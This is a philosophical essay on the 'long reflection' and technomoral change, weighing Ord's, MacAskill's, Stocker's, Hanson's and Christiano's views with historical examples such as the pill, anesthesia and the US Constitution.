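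Ord divides the future into three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", which *What is existential security* describes as a state in which the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. People then reflect, and finally they act on their conclusions.

Safety comes first because humanity is unlikely to survive for long if the risk stays as high as Ord estimates. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6. If every century were that dangerous, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 80 million. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, he put the risk from natural dangers alone at less than 1 in 1,000 per century. At that level, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be at least 90%.

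MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, and in another interview he mentioned a million years. He compares this to a young person thinking before choosing a career. If humanity survives for a billion years, 10,000 years is proportionally the same as seven hours of an 80-year life.

### What would stop and what would carry on

The long reflection wouldn't stop most change. Ord guesses that it might take centuries, and he compares it to the Renaissance, when people pursued intellectual projects for that long while ordinary life went on. He would postpone only bold steps that might be irreversible, such as genetically improving human beings or settling other galaxies. Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) quotes him as hoping for "a final answer" about which kind of future is best, but he thinks people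 can act before they reach it if they are confident enough in the broad shape of what they are aiming at.

He also doesn't recommend trying to slow technology down now. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he explained that if one country held back, others would probably move ahead. He did hope humanity would decide carefully whether to change human nature, rather than let everyone do as they liked.

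Under these rules, the authorities would presumably have allowed chloroform, the contraceptive pill and Facebook. They might have let clinics edit an embryo to prevent a fatal disease while barring parents from making edits that would gradually change the human species.

### The argument from technomoral change

The history of technomoral change suggests an argument against settling values in advance:

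1. What people value in a practice depends partly on living with it.
2. People can live with it only after deployment.
3. So values that people settle before deployment will be incomplete or will not last.

The first premise seems strongest for technologies that change people's relationships and habits, and weakest for those that inflict a familiar harm in a new way. It fits social media well, because people had to use it before they found out that they wanted to hide things from their mothers but not from their friends. It also fits hearing, if Paul is right that someone deaf from birth can't imagine it. But governments didn't need to live with blinding lasers before banning them, since an old rule against unnecessary suffering already suggested what was wrong with them.

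The second premise is too strong, because a few volunteers can live with a technology long before everyone else does. John Snow learned a great deal about chloroform in labour from a small number of patients, and parents considering an implant can talk to adults who have one. MacAskill suggests that AI systems might even create "new moral experiences" for people to learn from.

A small trial can't reveal effects that depend on widespread use or take decades to appear. Suppose researchers had given the pill to 500 unmarried couples in 1955. They could have learned about side effects and perhaps about the couples' happiness, but not what would happen to a woman who wanted to wait until marriage to have sex once most other women no longer did, because that depended on how many people used contraception. They would also have had to wait decades to hear from people who had grown up with the pill.

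Trying out a technology can itself be irreversible. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes MacAskill's worry about "value lock-in", an event that makes one set of values last for an extremely long time. The first space settlers might cause it, because their laws could determine who gets to use other worlds. Humanity would then learn something about living in space from a small colony, but perhaps too late to act on it.

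The two premises therefore hold for only some technologies. People could keep adopting most inventions during a long reflection, so the argument matters mainly for the steps that Ord would postpone, which are also the ones with the most at stake.

### Abandoned, mistaken or incomplete

The conclusion of the argument can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about earlier verdicts | What would establish it | What it would mean for the long reflection |
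|---|---|---|
| People will abandon them | Past reversals | Its answers may not last |
| They were mistaken | A standard that the technology didn't itself produce | More or better reflection might have helped |
| They could not have been complete | A reason why nobody could have known without living with the technology | Its answers should stay open to revision |

History alone establishes only the first claim, and only as a tendency. Obstetricians dropped their objections to anesthesia, and most Protestant churches dropped theirs to contraception, but Americans still object to human cloning after nearly thirty years. Scholars also write mostly about technologies that were widely adopted, so nobody knows how often people keep their initial judgments.

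Even if later generations were certain to overturn every early verdict, it would be unclear how to respond. People who trust those generations would leave them free to decide, while people who fear that technology will corrupt them would want to bind them before their values change, as Paul VI might have wished to do in 1968.

The claim that a technology's early critics were mistaken requires a moral judgment. A historian can't establish it by showing that later generations disagreed with the critics, because later approval is weak evidence when the technology has shaped the people who approve.

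The third claim needs an argument, like Paul's about hearing, that people could not have foreseen something, not just evidence that they didn't. Nobody in 1940 had the concept of brain death, but an imaginative doctor might have thought of a body that a machine kept breathing after its brain had died. Paul's argument covers what an experience is like and how it changes a person's preferences, but not every fact about what a technology does.

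An incomplete set of values can still be useful. People can rule out slavery on other planets without knowing what kind of family life would suit the settlers. The third claim is therefore a serious objection to the hope for a final answer, but a much weaker one to Ord's more modest requirement that people be confident in the broad shape of the future.

### Getting there without deciding first

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could reach the second stage without first making the decisions it was meant to consider there. For example, ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill has imagined that the people reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence, but whether humans should alter themselves is one of the main questions they would need to discuss.

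Ord hopes to avoid a world government. He guesses that countries could reach security with the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two of them from endangering everybody. This might work for dangers that only governments can create. If a small group could make a deadly pathogen at home, that minimum would include watching a great many people.

Keeping the agreement would also be hard. MacAskill's 10,000 years is about 500 generations, and even if each had a 99% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them would is less than 1%. Stocker argues that whoever settled the galaxy first might gain so much that breaking the agreement would be rational, and that everyone would know this. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent a breach. A country that gave up the chance to be first into space might think it was losing everything, whereas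 armies accepted the ban on blinding lasers partly because they lost little by it.

He also asks whether it is fair to make people give up so much for descendants thousands of years away. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who objected to treating the living as caryatids, carved figures holding up a floor for others to dance on. Ord's version would require less sacrifice than Herzen's image suggests, since people would keep most kinds of progress, but they might still lose something they badly wanted, such as a much longer life.

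Some philosophical questions can't wait for the second stage. A review of Ord's *The Precipice* points out that people need answers about probability and moral uncertainty to decide which risks to reduce first. Ord acknowledges that some ethical questions about the long-term future may be too urgent to postpone.

MichaelA also quotes Lukas Gloor, who objects to the idea that people should focus on surviving and leave moral questions to wiser descendants. He argues that if careful, compassionate thinkers end up in charge, humanity will already have avoided most of the bad futures. The greater danger, in his view, is that irreversible changes happen before such people have any control.

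### How waiting would change the people who wait

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a terrible idea. He argues that many small, reversible choices often add up within a few decades to a change that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

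Hanson exaggerates what Ord wants to stop, but the point about small choices is a problem for Ord's distinction. Doctors prescribed the pill to one woman at a time, and each woman could stop taking it. No official in 1960 would have classed a prescription as an irreversible step for humanity, yet the sexual norms of that year would now be very hard to restore. Values would keep changing throughout the reflection if the authorities allowed everything that looked minor, but also stopping things that might add up would lead to something like Hanson's static world.

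He concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think more about especially important actions. A moratorium on heritable gene editing would be one example. He objects to stopping practically irreversible change everywhere for centuries.

Stocker suggests that if Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, philosophers in a long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. He imagines that humanity could reach the reflection only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, and asks whether the philosophers would admit that those minds had mattered. He also doubts that philosophy improves when it is cut off from events, since Thucydides could not have written his history without living through a war. He suspects that no single answer exists, because good ways of life can be incompatible.

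One critic of MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, worries that people would also get worse at reasoning if growth stopped. The critic argues that commerce and war punish those who misunderstand the world, and that engineering teaches people to follow an argument carefully. Without growth, people would compete over fixed resources and use moral arguments as weapons. The critic cites Japan, which apparently made no great advance during its long isolation, but one country is weak evidence. The critic admits that it isn't entirely clear whether MacAskill's plan would forbid growth.

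This worry seems reasonable for factual questions but weaker for moral ones, because competition may keep people's thinking sharp without making it fairer. A merchant who misjudges his customers loses money, but a slave trader could grow rich while being wrong about slavery.

In a 2019 online discussion, one participant gave a reason to doubt that the long reflection would succeed. Violent upheavals in values, such as China's Cultural Revolution, have tended to fade, after which longer trends resume, but new technologies that people adopt during the reflection might break this pattern. During such an upheaval, people might abandon the reflection and use powerful AI to make their values permanent. The participant still thought the long reflection might be worth pursuing, because the alternatives looked bad too.

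### Separating thought from competition

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggests how people could reflect without first stopping everyone else. He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who want time to work out what they want but can't risk falling behind. They could agree to stop competing, but they would have to halt even economic growth that might later give one of them an advantage. Instead, they could let trustworthy AI systems earn money and defend them while they think. Once they know what they want, they tell the systems how to use the gains. Christiano calls this decoupling deliberation from competition.

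He admits that the separation would be incomplete. Alice and Bob learn by talking to each other, but talking also lets them manipulate each other. If Alice becomes much more powerful before they reach an agreement, she has less reason to compromise. Competition can also be useful because it takes resources away from people with badly mistaken ideas.

Technology could still influence people's values even if competition didn't. Christiano expects many people to go on living recognizable lives, changing slowly as they talk and raise children. If they avoid new technologies, they will know little about living with them, but if they adopt them, their values will change as other people's have. Under his plan, they probably wouldn't have to adopt a technology just to keep up, so their approval of it would at least be better evidence that it is good.

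### Using AI to think faster

Stocker thinks the best reply to the problem of keeping the peace for 10,000 years is that the reflection might be short. By one estimate, all the human brains in history have performed about 10³⁶ operations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² per second, so it could match that total in a millionth of a second. But people would have to build the computer first, and they might make irreversible mistakes while building it.

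*For A Deep Reflection*, an essay from 2026, makes a similar proposal but cites fewer large numbers. With AI's help, people might learn more in a few years than they could alone in a thousand, so a "deep" reflection need not be long. The essay's best argument, drawn from history, is that it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to make no serious moral error. Had people settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and settlers who left today might take factory farming.

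That is a good reason to think before leaving, but it doesn't show that people can learn everything they need to by thinking. Approval of premarital sex took about two generations to catch up with the pill. A faster computer could have found more arguments about contraception in 1960, but people would still have needed the same time to grow up. Simulating those lives accurately might help, though if the simulated people were conscious, running the simulation would mean deploying the technology on them.

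A reader of the essay objected that errors build up in a long chain of reasoning, in morality as elsewhere, unless people check it against the world. The reader favoured reflecting while humanity expands rather than beforehand. This would work for mistakes people can correct, but some decisions, such as sending a ship to another star, are hard to reverse.

Bentham's Bulldog argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that AI systems should eventually make most of the important decisions, provided they have proved trustworthy and much more intelligent than humans. The systems would also have to remain willing to change their values in response to new evidence. In 2018, MacAskill called it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they supply arguments and humans make the judgments, at least for a long time.

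### A good place to stop on the way

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a society on course for an excellent future even though its members don't yet know what that future looks like. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes that humanity aim for viatopia. Just as a teenager who hasn't chosen a career can still see the point of a good education, a society could seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep its options open and help people reflect on their values. MacAskill no longer assumes that this stage must last a long time.

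He also defines a viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society would just qualify if it had a 60% chance of reaching such an outcome, a 10% chance of a disaster as bad as that outcome is good, and a 30% chance of a future worth nothing. Its expected value would be 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, of the best outcome's value.

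Applying MacAskill's definition of viatopia requires deciding how good each future would be, which is the question he wants to leave open. The list of useful things is easier to apply because people with different values can agree on much of it. But one reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be better at describing a viatopia. Another, Wei Dai, pointed out that MacAskill wants better arguments to win over time, but people disagree strongly about which arguments are better.

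Technomoral change is a weaker objection to viatopia than to a final answer. MacAskill mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of many communities, each pursuing its own vision, with members free to leave. One community could allow heritable editing and another forbid it, and outsiders could watch the results over several generations. They would learn things they could not have learned by reflecting in advance. This works less well when effects cross borders, as they would if edited people moved away and had children elsewhere. Migration is also an imperfect test of which society is better, because a pleasant society might depend on newcomers raised elsewhere.

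### Fixing only procedures and prohibitions

People could also settle how to make decisions and leave the decisions for later. Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill in February 2026, says MacAskill compares this to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which fixed a process that left room for experiment. Ord has also compared the first two stages of his plan to designing a constitution for humanity. He suggests that a society could delay its most dangerous choices, or require a large majority for them, without forbidding them forever.

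A procedure can protect bad values as well as good ones. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it also barred amending that clause before then. Amendments needed the approval of three quarters of the states, so the 15 slave states of 1860 could have blocked an amendment abolishing slavery until the country had 60 states. It took a civil war to get one ratified. Slaves had no vote on these rules, and a procedure for the long-term future would similarly leave out most of the people, and perhaps other minds, it affected.

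Governments can ban one kind of technology without settling what a good life is, as they did with blinding laser weapons. A ban can also expire. President Clinton's advisers wanted the ban on human cloning to do so, which would have made politicians look again at what scientists and the public had learned. An expiry date makes sense for cloning, because a lapse might lead to only a few births before Congress restored the ban. It would be much riskier for a ban on settling other stars, because somebody might leave during a single lapse, before the ban could be restored.
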